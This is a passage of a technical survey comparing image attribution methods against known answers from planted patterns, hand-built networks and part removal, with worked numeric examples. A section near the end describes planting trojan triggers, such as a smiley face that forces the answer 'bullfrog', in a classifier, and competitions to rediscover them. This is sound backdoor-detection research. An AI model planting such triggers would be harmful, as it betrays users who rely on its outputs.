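Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The map's absolute values and the known answer each add up to 1, with the answer spread evenly over the planted pixels. Suppose the stroke fills the third column of the 10 by 10 image:

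| Where the map puts its attribution | Precision at 10 | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on the column next to the stroke | 0 | 0 | 1 pixel |
| Evenly on the last column | 0 | 0 | 7 pixels |
| Evenly on the whole image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 pixels |
| Only on the stroke's top pixel | 0.18 | 1 | 4.5 pixels |

When pixels tie, the precision is averaged over random ways of breaking the tie. The earth mover's distance penalizes a map only slightly for being off by one pixel, which is useful for methods that blur. But it ranks a uniform grey map above one that highlights only the top of the stroke, even though the second map is correct if the network uses only the top.

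The area under the ROC curve is another score to treat with care. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted pixel ranks above a randomly chosen background pixel. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, planted two round lesions, each 10 pixels across, in images of 140 by 192 pixels. The lesions cover about 0.6% of the image. If a map ranked every lesion pixel below 5% of the background pixels and above the rest, the area under the curve would be 0.95, but precision at $k$ would be zero because more than 1,300 background pixels would outrank the lesions. In their results, the area under the curve was fairly high for almost every method, including ones whose maps looked poor.

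For small patterns, it makes sense to report precision and mass accuracy together, along with the same figures for the comparison maps. The average also needs a measure of spread across images, because a method that scores 0.9 on half the images and 0.1 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on every image.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, ran the most systematic test of this kind on simple shapes. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris. One is shaped like a T and the other like an L. There are four classification tasks:

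| Task | What separates the classes | What a classifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | Take a weighted sum of pixels |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background noise up or down | Respond to the strength of the noise, since average brightness gives nothing away |
| Rigid | A T or an L in any position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | Recognise a shape wherever it is |
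| XOR | Both shapes are always present, each lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether they match | Combine the two shapes, since neither is informative alone |

When the shapes have fixed positions, both positions count as the known answer, because a missing T is as informative as a present L. Zhou and colleagues take the same precaution with watermarks.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and photographs. Clark and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier (a linear one, a network of dense layers and a convolutional network) and applied sixteen attribution methods. For comparison, they used maps made from random numbers, the outputs of two edge filters, and the image itself with negative values set to zero. They scored the maps by precision, mass accuracy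 and earth mover's distance, which they divided by the largest possible distance and subtracted from 1.

The methods often did not score significantly better than random maps or edge filters. On some tasks with smoothed noise, a Laplace filter beat nearly all of them. This filter subtracts the average of a pixel's neighbours from the pixel, so it uses no information about the classifier or the task. Results were better for convolutional networks on the rigid task, where the shapes move and rotate. This task is the closest to recognising handwriting, where strokes also vary in position. Maps for different kinds of classifier could differ greatly on the same problem.

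The Laplace filter succeeds partly because of the images used. If smooth noise changes by 0.05 from one pixel to the next and a shape's edge adds a step of 0.5, the filter responds ten times as strongly at the edge, which is hard for any method to beat. The result still matters in practice, because a researcher who sees a crisp outline of a T in an attribution map would be inclined to credit the method. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that maps favour visually salient features whether or not those features carry information about the label.

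The background also changed the ranking of methods in Budding and colleagues' lesion test, which placed identical lesions on artificial noise and on brain scans. Plain gradients and one version of LRP gave clearer maps on the scans, while guided backpropagation gave clearer maps on the noise. Some methods marked lesions on images without any, mostly on the scans. Precision and mass accuracy can't measure this error, because both compare a map with the planted pixels, and these images have none.

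Maps may also score low on images with smoothed noise because the classifier uses background pixels. Neighbouring background pixels in these images carry the same noise as the pixels of the shape, so a good classifier can use them to cancel that noise. A faithful map will then put attribution on the background, which XAI-TRIS scores as an error.

### The dispute over suppressors

An input that helps a model in this way is a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two inputs:

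$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The signal $z$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $\eta$ is noise. For example, $x_1 = z + \eta$ could be a stroke pixel seen through haze, and $x_2 = \eta$ a corner pixel that shows only the haze. The corner pixel alone carries no information about the class, but subtracting it from the stroke pixel removes the haze, so the best score is $x_1 - x_2 = z$.

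Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, so that $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the score is 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of 3 and $x_2$ an attribution of −2. Occlusion gives the same numbers. Wilming and colleagues show that plain gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP also credit the suppressor. (Their printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear score, but the corrected formula leads to the same conclusion.)

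A suppressor can even get the larger share. If the noise in the two inputs has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and noise three times as strong in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only informative input. Keeping only the top-ranked pixel would therefore keep the suppressor and drop the informative input.

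Haufe and colleagues argue that such maps mislead the people who rely on them. A radiologist will take a highlighted patch of tissue for a sign of disease, and a scientist looking for new markers will want to investigate it. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose the statistical association property, which requires that any input with a nonzero attribution be statistically associated with the label. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then marks age as important. A map can also highlight a protected attribute, such as sex, when the model uses it only to remove its influence from other inputs.

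They add that you can't tell from the weights alone whether an input provides evidence or removes noise. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, weights of 1 and −1 would mean that the model combines two pieces of evidence. If they share noise, the same weights mean that the model uses one input to remove noise from the other. A method that uses only the model can't distinguish these cases.

The argument for crediting $x_2$ is that the function depends on it, since changing $x_2$ from 2 to 0 with $x_1$ held fixed raises the score from 1 to 3. A map that left $x_2$ blank would falsely suggest that painting over the corner wouldn't affect the classifier. Chen and colleagues, who favour this view for loan decisions, tested it on loan data. They changed applicants' top-ranked features to average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell far more when the features were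 ranked by Shapley values that break the links between features than when they were ranked by Shapley values that preserve them.

Shapley values that respect correlations in the data can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and these values still credited body mass index because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. This is an error when the goal is to find what a classifier uses, but it can help when the goal is to find causes in the data. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, of which 40 affected the outcome, these values recovered more of the 40 than Shapley values that ignore correlations.

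Shapley values of this kind also fail Haufe and colleagues' requirement that a suppressor get zero attribution. In the two-input example, they give the suppressor $x_2$ the amount $\tfrac12\big(z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid x_1]\big)$, half of what it adds to an estimate based on $x_1$ alone. The Pattern method and a measure called FIRM do give the suppressor zero. The Pattern method uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is zero for $x_2$ because $z$ and $\eta$ are independent. FIRM uses the model's average output at each value of the input.

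Much of the disagreement arises because "changing $x_2$" can mean either thickening the haze or editing the corner pixel in the image file. Haufe and colleagues say that in an equivalent example, intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true of thickening the haze, because $x_1$ changes too. With $\eta = 4$, the inputs are 5 and 4, and the score is still 1. Editing only the corner pixel does change the score, and this is the kind of change that occlusion and integrated gradients make.

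*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that variables can be informative only in combination, as in the XOR task of *XAI-TRIS*. If the statistical association property were applied one pixel at a time, it would require a blank map for that task, although the known answer contains both shapes. Separating the shapes from suppressors therefore takes another criterion, and the benchmark relies on the experimenter's knowledge of how the images were made.

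Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose a method called PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It first fits a linear approximation to the network around one image, as LIME does, then measures how each input varies with that approximation's output across similar training images. They use the model's output rather than the label because using the label would explain the task instead of the model.

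One test case has two signals hidden by shared noise, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so a suitable score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. For $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 1$, the gradient is $(2, 1, -1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$, which contains only noise, looks as important as $x_2$. PatternLocal gives attributions in the proportions $(2, 1, 0)$. It also did better than other methods on *XAI-TRIS*, with fewer false positives, though that benchmark is built on the assumption that suppressors should get no attribution. PatternLocal needs enough training images similar to the one it explains.

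$x_2$ has to get credit if the question is which pixels a classifier uses. Haufe and colleagues are right that people routinely mistake that credit for evidence about the label. They also accept that different users need different explanations, including developers who want to know every input a model uses. An experimenter can mostly avoid the dispute by planting patterns on a plain background or on independent noise, where the surrounding pixels can't help the network cancel noise in the pattern. On any other background, replacing the pixels around the pattern and recording the network's score will show whether it uses them.

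### When the rule involves several objects

Tests with planted features usually have one pattern and one rule. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) instead uses up to three white objects, placed at random on a black 64 by 64 image: a letter A or B, a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. Any of the three can be missing, which makes twelve combinations.

They trained networks on seven labelling rules. In the two simple rules, the label depends only on the large box or only on the letter. The other five involve several objects. For example, one requires both boxes, and another depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if it isn't. To confirm that a network had learned its rule, they tested it on new images of each combination, including images that differed in a single object.

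For each map, Kim and colleagues computed the mass accuracy on the relevant objects and the share of attribution on irrelevant ones. They counted a mass accuracy above 0.5 as a success. On the simple rules, most of the ten main methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two modified gradient methods did not. Only DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule succeeded on every combination for both simple rules.

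On the complex rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only narrowly passed on average. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every combination for a complex rule, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so nobody could have worked out the rule from its maps. Results were similar with two larger networks, and worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

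The threshold of 0.5 is less demanding than it looks. Many of the successful methods multiply by the input, so only the white objects can share the attribution. If the letter has 40 pixels, the large box makes up 100 of the 156 white pixels when everything is present. The image itself, used as a map, would score 0.64 and pass the large-box test. This advantage may be why plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which don't multiply by the input, did so much worse. It would also partly explain why scores fell as more irrelevant objects appeared. Kim and colleagues included random maps and an edge filter for comparison, but the raw image is the baseline that methods need to beat here.

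A map that gives some attribution to an irrelevant letter may not be wrong. Correct predictions show that the letter doesn't change the decision, but it may still change the score. If the letter lowers the score from 9 to 7, the map is right to give it some attribution. Recording the scores for images with and without the letter would show how much of the apparently misplaced attribution was an error.

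### Does the network use the whole shape?

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) planted filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use different scenes from the training images. Four photograph networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they can't have identified the class from the background.

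One study used cosine similarity to compare ten methods' maps with a mask of the planted shape. The similarity is 1 when a map is proportional to the mask and 0 when the two don't overlap. The aim was to find which of the scores that don't require a known answer agree best with this one, which does. Average Drop, a widely used score that measures how much confidence falls when only the highlighted areas remain visible, agreed least.

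All this depends on the mask being right, and Domeniconi and colleagues say that they "reasonably assume" it matches what the networks use. High accuracy doesn't establish that, since a network could tell the outlines apart by their corners alone. Suppose it uses 9 pixels of a 100-pixel shape equally. Compare three maps that each spread their attribution evenly:

| Map | Cosine similarity to the mask | Mass accuracy |
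|---|---|---|
| The 9 pixels the network uses | 0.30 | 1 |
| The whole shape | 1 | 1 |
| The whole shape and 900 background pixels | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Cosine similarity puts the correct map last. Mass accuracy accepts it, but can't tell it from the map of the whole shape.

The mask may also be too small. A shape of random colour is visible only by contrast with its surroundings, so a network has to compare pixels on both sides of the edge. The pixels just outside the shape carry no information about the class on their own, but they act like $x_2$ in the suppressor example. Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background, including these pixels, as an error. If the mask of an empty circle covers only the line, it also leaves out the interior, which distinguishes an empty circle from a filled one.

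The other tests make the same assumption to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues' score requires the network to rely on something inside the altered region, but any part will do. Kim and colleagues verify the rule object by object, so if the network looks only at a box's corners, a correct map can still score well on their mass accuracy, but not on the intersection over union they also report. In *XAI-TRIS*, precision and the earth mover's distance both assume that the network uses the entire tetromino, while mass accuracy doesn't. If a convolutional network recognises an L by its one bend, a method that correctly highlights only the bend would lose marks on precision.

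A small planted pattern, such as a 2 by 2 square, leaves the network little room to use only part of it, but coarse methods such as Grad-CAM lack the resolution to locate the square. One can erase a larger pattern piece by piece and treat only the pieces that change the network's score as the known answer. That answer comes from occlusion, so it can't fairly be used to compare occlusion with integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues avoid this circularity by setting a network's weights by hand.

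## Taking the known answer from the network itself

An experimenter can plant a pattern in the images, but training determines whether the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues relate this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many models reach the same accuracy using different information.

The alternative is to get the known answer from the network. An experimenter can write the network's weights by hand, remove whole parts of an object and record how the score changes, or train a network on a secret rule and see whether anyone can recover the rule.

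### Writing the weights by hand

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a classifier of small synthetic images without any training. Each image is a 3 by 3 grid of cells, and a cell can hold a 6 by 6 pixel pattern called a concept. A concept consists of parts that are 3 by 3 pixels each. Filters in the first layer detect the parts, and the later layers combine the results by logic. Each unit cuts off its weighted sum below 0 and above 1, so three settings of the weights are enough:

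| Operation | Weights | Bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ OR $b$ | 1, 1 | 0 | $\min(1,\ a+b)$ |
| $a$ AND $b$ | 1, 1 | −1 | $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ |
| NOT $a$ | −1 | 1 | $1-a$ |

The first two operations are the two-stroke functions from the earlier sections. Convolutional layers use these operations to combine parts into concepts, and dense layers use them to combine concepts into five classes. Two classes require the concept in one particular cell, and a third requires it in two cells at once. The fourth requires it in exactly one of two cells, and the fifth requires it to be absent from four cells.

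Brandt and colleagues find each pixel's contribution by working backwards from the class score. AND and NOT pass their full influence to every input, while OR divides its influence among the active inputs. When the influence reaches a part, each pixel's contribution is that influence times its filter weight times its brightness. Every part contains a row of three pixels with brightness ½, 1 and ½ and filter weights of 1, 0 and −1. With an influence of 1, their contributions are ½, 0 and −½. The brightest pixel contributes nothing, and its two equally bright neighbours have opposite effects, so a map that copies the image gets this row wrong. If a class depends on a concept being absent, the calculation uses 1 minus the brightness, so dark pixels get the credit.

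The weights are known exactly, but the way of dividing the credit is still a choice. Take the rule ($a$ OR $b$) AND $c$, in an image where all three features are present:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues' rule | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Occlusion, or gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from black, or Shapley values | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ |
| The same, rescaled so that the largest value is 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

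No standard method reproduces the first row, even after rescaling, although each is correct by its own definition. The test is therefore better for checking whether a map marks the right pixels with the right sign than for checking whether it gives them the right amounts.

Brandt and colleagues evaluated 14 methods separately on the pixels that raise the score and those that lower it. Their precision is roughly the mass accuracy on pixels of the correct sign, and their recall is 1 minus the average error on those pixels.

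| Method | Precision, positive | Recall, positive | Precision, negative | Recall, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

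Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. A map without negative values has a negative precision of 1 by definition, which explains Grad-CAM's perfect score. Recall scores are also inflated, because a blank map scores above zero. If each negative pixel contributes −0.4, a blank map is off by 0.4 and scores 0.6.

Integrated gradients did best, but the test favours it. The known answer multiplies weights by brightness, as gradient times input does, and a black baseline is right for classes that require a concept to be present. The test disadvantages occlusion, probably because each patch covers neighbouring pixels whose effects have opposite signs and blends those effects.

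### A class decided by absence

No method fully explained the images in the fifth class, which belong there because they lack a concept. Suppose a detector outputs $a = \text{ReLU}(z - 1)$, where $z$ measures how well the pixels match the concept, and the class score is $1 - a$. In an empty cell, $z$ is 0, so the detector is off. Brightening a pixel slightly leaves it off, so the gradient is zero and a plain gradient map is blank, although such a map revealed the gap in a 3 when the score was $-g$. Integrated gradients from a black baseline is also blank, because the black image lacks the concept too. With a baseline that contains the concept, the score rises from 0 to 1 along the path, and the attributions add up to 1.

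Absence hardly affects the averages in the table, because only 32 of the 304 images belong to the fifth class. Brandt and colleagues left three of the five concepts out of the last two classes because the known answer was ambiguous for those concepts.

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, extend the approach to a hand-built vision transformer. They presented the work in August 2026 and report four problems:

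- Maps are not equally faithful for positive and negative pixels.
- Methods highlight every copy of a concept even when only some copies affect the output.
- They explain nonlinear relationships incorrectly.
- They don't show that an image belongs to a class because a feature is absent.

The 2023 experiments suggest how some of these arise. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which detects every copy of the concept, but only the later dense layers discard the copies in irrelevant cells. For the class that requires the concept in exactly one of two cells, a full explanation must mark both the filled cell and the empty one. Only LIME, DeconvNet (an older gradient method) and a Shapley method did this even partly.

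### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues built a network with a simpler task. Its images contain four patches of differently coloured pixels on a dark grey background, and the class is the colour with the most pixels. The network recognises a colour by checking its red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The check uses two formulas:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

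The first outputs 1 when $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The second therefore outputs 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Adding the three colour checks and subtracting 2 gives 1 only for an exact match. Later layers count the matches, so each colour's score is the number of pixels of that colour.

The known answer follows from the counting. Zhang and colleagues explain the probability of the winning colour, so each pixel of that colour counts +1, each pixel of the other three colours counts −1, and each background pixel counts 0.

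Trained networks respond erratically to unfamiliar images, and Zhang and colleagues imitated this too. They added channels that switch on for any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and connected these channels to the counting layers with random weights. The background has the value 20 in all three colours, so pure black makes the network's scores unpredictable even though it looks almost the same to a person.

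A method passed if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reached 0.5. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background but failed when it was black. Every background pixel differs from the black baseline by 20 levels, so integrated gradients scatters red and blue across the background instead of leaving it blank.

LIME failed with one algorithm for dividing the image into regions, narrowly passed with another, and passed comfortably with a third. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that estimates Shapley values, passed only when the test ignored signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. But they used a black baseline, which is wrong for this network, and that may have caused the failure.

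A second hand-built network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. For an image with 100 white pixels, the output is 10. Erasing any one of them lowers the output to 9, so occlusion gives each white pixel an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients gives each 0.1, because its attributions have to add up to 10. The two maps are the same after rescaling. But with 90 white pixels, the output is 0, as it is for a black image, so integrated gradients gives every pixel zero, although erasing one white pixel would raise the output to 29.

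The correct baseline for this network is black. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP had nearly perfect precision and recall on nearly all images. Grad-CAM and occlusion with 5 by 5 patches ranked lower.

This network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many as a small ResNet. It is large enough to be a realistic architecture, but each unit has one clearly defined function. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

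### Removing one part at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, train their networks first and then measure the answer. They made 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To measure how much a network relies on a bird's beak, they render the same bird without it and record how far the network's score for that species falls.

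Rendering the bird again avoids the artificial edges of a grey patch, but a bird without a beak would still be unlike the complete birds in an ordinary training set. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed zero to five random parts from half of the training images. Such an image counts as an example of every species that has the remaining parts.

To score a map, they add up its attribution within each part and compare the ranking of the five parts with the ranking of the measured drops. In the resulting score, 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no relationship:

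| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Even 0.79 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues call this a weakness of every method they examined.

The known answer itself may be partly responsible. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately. But the parts of these birds are highly redundant, because the dataset uses only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations, chosen at random. If a bird loses its tail, the chance that no other species shares its remaining four parts is about 86%. For any other part, the chance is above 90%. A network can therefore usually still identify the species with certainty when a bird is missing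 one part, so the drop may be small even for a part the network normally uses. Occlusion showed the same weakness with $\min(1, a+b)$.

The birds in the dataset have five parts, so there are only 32 combinations of present and missing parts. Rendering all 32 would give exact Shapley values and interactions for the parts. The rendered images would also resemble the training images, which include birds with any number of parts missing.

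### The same test on silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, which made them more like digits. Without their colours, three species became indistinguishable from others, leaving 47 species. The researchers trained the last layers of a ResNet-50 on the silhouettes and reached an F1 score of 0.89. The known answer is again the drop in output when a part disappears, and it is valid even for images the network misclassifies.

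They compared the maps with this answer in three ways. Similarity scales the map and the answer so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so a perfect match scores 1. The area under the ROC curve, introduced earlier, is 0.5 for guessing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, so lower is better.

| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve | Divergence |
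|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

KernelSHAP is the SHAP method from the earlier comparison on ten zeros. The averages hide a great deal of variation. Similarity for integrated gradients has a standard deviation of 0.430, close to the largest possible for an average of 0.380, so many of its maps must have scored near 0 or near 1. (The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP's similarity, 1.210, is impossible on this scale and matches the one for its divergence, so it is probably a misprint.)

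Removing a part from a silhouette can also add a visible shape. An eye inside a white head is invisible, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe removing a part as setting its pixels to black, which would cut an eye-shaped hole in the head. The measured drop would then reflect the network's response to the hole, since no eye was visible in the intact silhouette. Blacking out the crossing of an 8 would raise the same problem.

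### Does this answer favour occlusion?

A known answer found by removing parts is itself an occlusion map, as is one found by erasing a planted pattern piece by piece. Using it to compare integrated gradients with occlusion that uses the same masks would therefore unfairly favour occlusion. It is uncertain whether it also favours other methods that hide regions.

The results for the coloured birds suggest that the test favours, to some extent, methods that hide parts of the image. RISE, which hides random regions, beat integrated gradients by 0.06 on VGG16 and by 0.14 on the vision transformer. It trailed by 0.03 on ResNet-50, but that difference means little because retraining the network or enlarging the test set changed scores by up to about 0.03. However, Grad-CAM also beat integrated gradients on VGG16 and the transformer without hiding anything, so the test may instead favour smooth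 maps, which both RISE and Grad-CAM produce.

The results on the silhouettes are also mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide regions of the image, led clearly on two of the three measures. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain the two methods' lead on the area under the curve by the algorithm that divides the image into regions, because it separates the bird from the background before anything is hidden. RISE has no such step and did no better than the gradient methods.

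RISE also differed from occlusion because its settings kept each area visible with probability 0.1. It therefore measured what a part adds to a nearly empty image. For $\max(0, a+b-1)$, RISE gives each stroke a difference of only 0.1, while occlusion gives 1.

The objection is therefore decisive against one comparison but only moderately strong against the rest. Exact Shapley values, computed from the 32 versions of each bird, would give a second known answer. If the methods ranked differently against this second answer, the original ranking would partly reflect how the test divides credit.

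### Recovering a hidden rule

A public challenge in 2023 asked entrants to recover a secret labelling rule from a trained network and explain how the network computed it. The challenge's author invented a rule that labelled about half of the MNIST images class 1 and the rest class 0, then trained a small convolutional network on those labels. The network reached 95.58% accuracy on test images. Entrants received the network and, as a hint, one MNIST image of a "1".

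Two researchers solved it without relying on attribution maps. They began with the activations of the 200 units just before the output. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce these to two dimensions that held about 90% of the variation. Plotted in these dimensions, the images formed a V, with those the network put in class 0 at the corner and those it put in class 1 along the two arms.

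They then used feature visualisation, which searches for an input that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Many of the resulting pictures resembled a "1" or its negative. When they put the hint image through the network, it landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative pointed exactly along the other.

This suggested that the rule depends on how similar an image is to the hint. They settled on the similarity sum

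$$s = \sum_i x_i\left(t_i - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the image and $t_i$ its brightness in the hint, both from 0 to 1. Images with $s$ between about −67.9 and −30.4 are class 0, and all others are class 1. About 17,000 images lie above this band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. Images very like the hint and images very unlike it thus share a class. The recovered rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels, and the challenge's author confirmed the solution.

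They tested the explanation by changing the network's internal activations. They had identified 48 units that respond to the "1", 31 that respond to its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting units to zero didn't work as a test, because the baseline problem also occurs inside the network. The second group's resting effect on the score is below zero, so removing it pushed almost every image into class 1. They instead disabled each group by setting its units to their lowest values in the dataset. Disabling the second group reduced accuracy to chance on images like the negative and barely affected the others. Disabling the first group had the opposite effect.

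A stricter test replaced each unit's activation with its activation on another image that the explanation treats as equivalent. About 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

### Why the same pixel can count for and against a class

Compared with black, pixel $i$ adds exactly $x_i(t_i - \tfrac12)$ to the similarity sum. A white pixel on the hint's stroke adds ½, and a white pixel off the stroke subtracts ½. These contributions don't depend on the rest of the image. The effect on the class does. A convenient score for class 1 is how far $s$ lies outside the band:

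$$S = |s + 49.2| - 18.7$$

It is positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. Its gradient with respect to pixel $i$ is $t_i - \tfrac12$ when $s$ is above −49.2, and minus that amount when $s$ is below. Suppose an image contains ten white pixels off the hint's stroke, which together contribute −5 to $s$:

| Image | $s$ before and after erasing them | $S$ before and after | Occlusion's attribution |
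|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the hint | −20, −15 | 10.5, 15.5 | −5 |
| Much unlike the hint | −80, −75 | 12.1, 7.1 | +5 |

The same ink is evidence against class 1 in the first image and for it in the second. Averaging the maps of all class 1 images would largely cancel out the ink's attributions, which could make it look as if the network ignores these pixels.

Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives a different answer for the second image. A black image has $s = 0$, so the rule puts it in class 1 with $S = 30.5$, although it shares no ink with the hint. As the digit brightens, $s$ falls steadily from 0 to −80 and passes −49.2 after 61.5% of the path. The gradient changes sign there, so its average is only 0.23 times $t_i - \tfrac12$. The ten pixels get $0.23 \times (-5) = -1.15$. All the attributions add up to −18.4, as completeness requires.

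For the same image and rule, occlusion gives these pixels +5 and integrated gradients gives them −1.15. Both signs are correct, because erasing the pixels moves the image towards class 0, and ink of this kind makes the image score lower than a blank one. Neither map shows that class 0 occupies a middle band of similarity values. To see this, one must compare maps across many images or plot the score against the similarity.

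The recovered rule could serve as a known answer for testing attribution methods. It describes the intended labels, and the network's labels differ from the rule's on 3.8% of images. A fair test would leave those images out and compute maps from the network's score, which needn't have the exact shape of $S$. Recovering the rule also depended heavily on the hint, since the rule is built around that image.

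### Rediscovering trojans

A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a photograph classifier. With one, pasting a smiley face onto a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other triggers were a texture applied to the whole image or a real object such as a fork.

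One study tested 16 attribution methods on photographs with a pasted trigger and measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's outline. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and a few others beat the edge detector modestly on average.

This is weak evidence that occlusion is the most faithful method. The triggers are squares 64 pixels wide, and occlusion produces solid blocks because it slides a solid patch across the image, while gradient maps tend to be speckled. A map that marked only a random tenth of the trigger's pixels would have no false positives, yet its correlation with the full square would be only about 0.30. The network may also use just part of a trigger, which is the original difficulty with planted data.

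Attribution can only mark a trigger in an image that already contains one. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate pictures of possible triggers from the network alone. They showed each method's pictures to 100 people and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

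A follow-up competition improved on that record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries also identified all four further secret trojans, which were triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two used a trained image generator. The other compared the network's sensitivity to thousands of words with that of a clean network. No method reliably helped people find the trojans triggered by a texture, where there is no single region to point at.

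## Checking that a map reflects the network and not just the picture

In *XAI-TRIS*, a Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on some tasks, although its output would be the same for a perfect digit classifier and a network with random weights. The filter traces the outlines of objects, where people expect the important pixels to be.

An attribution method can produce a map that depends little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and made a map with guided backpropagation. They then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. The two maps were almost indistinguishable, so the first map was not evidence of what the network had learned.

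### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned this comparison into two tests. The first scrambles the weights:

1. Make maps for a set of test images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers.
3. Make the maps again for the same images and measure how similar they are to the originals.
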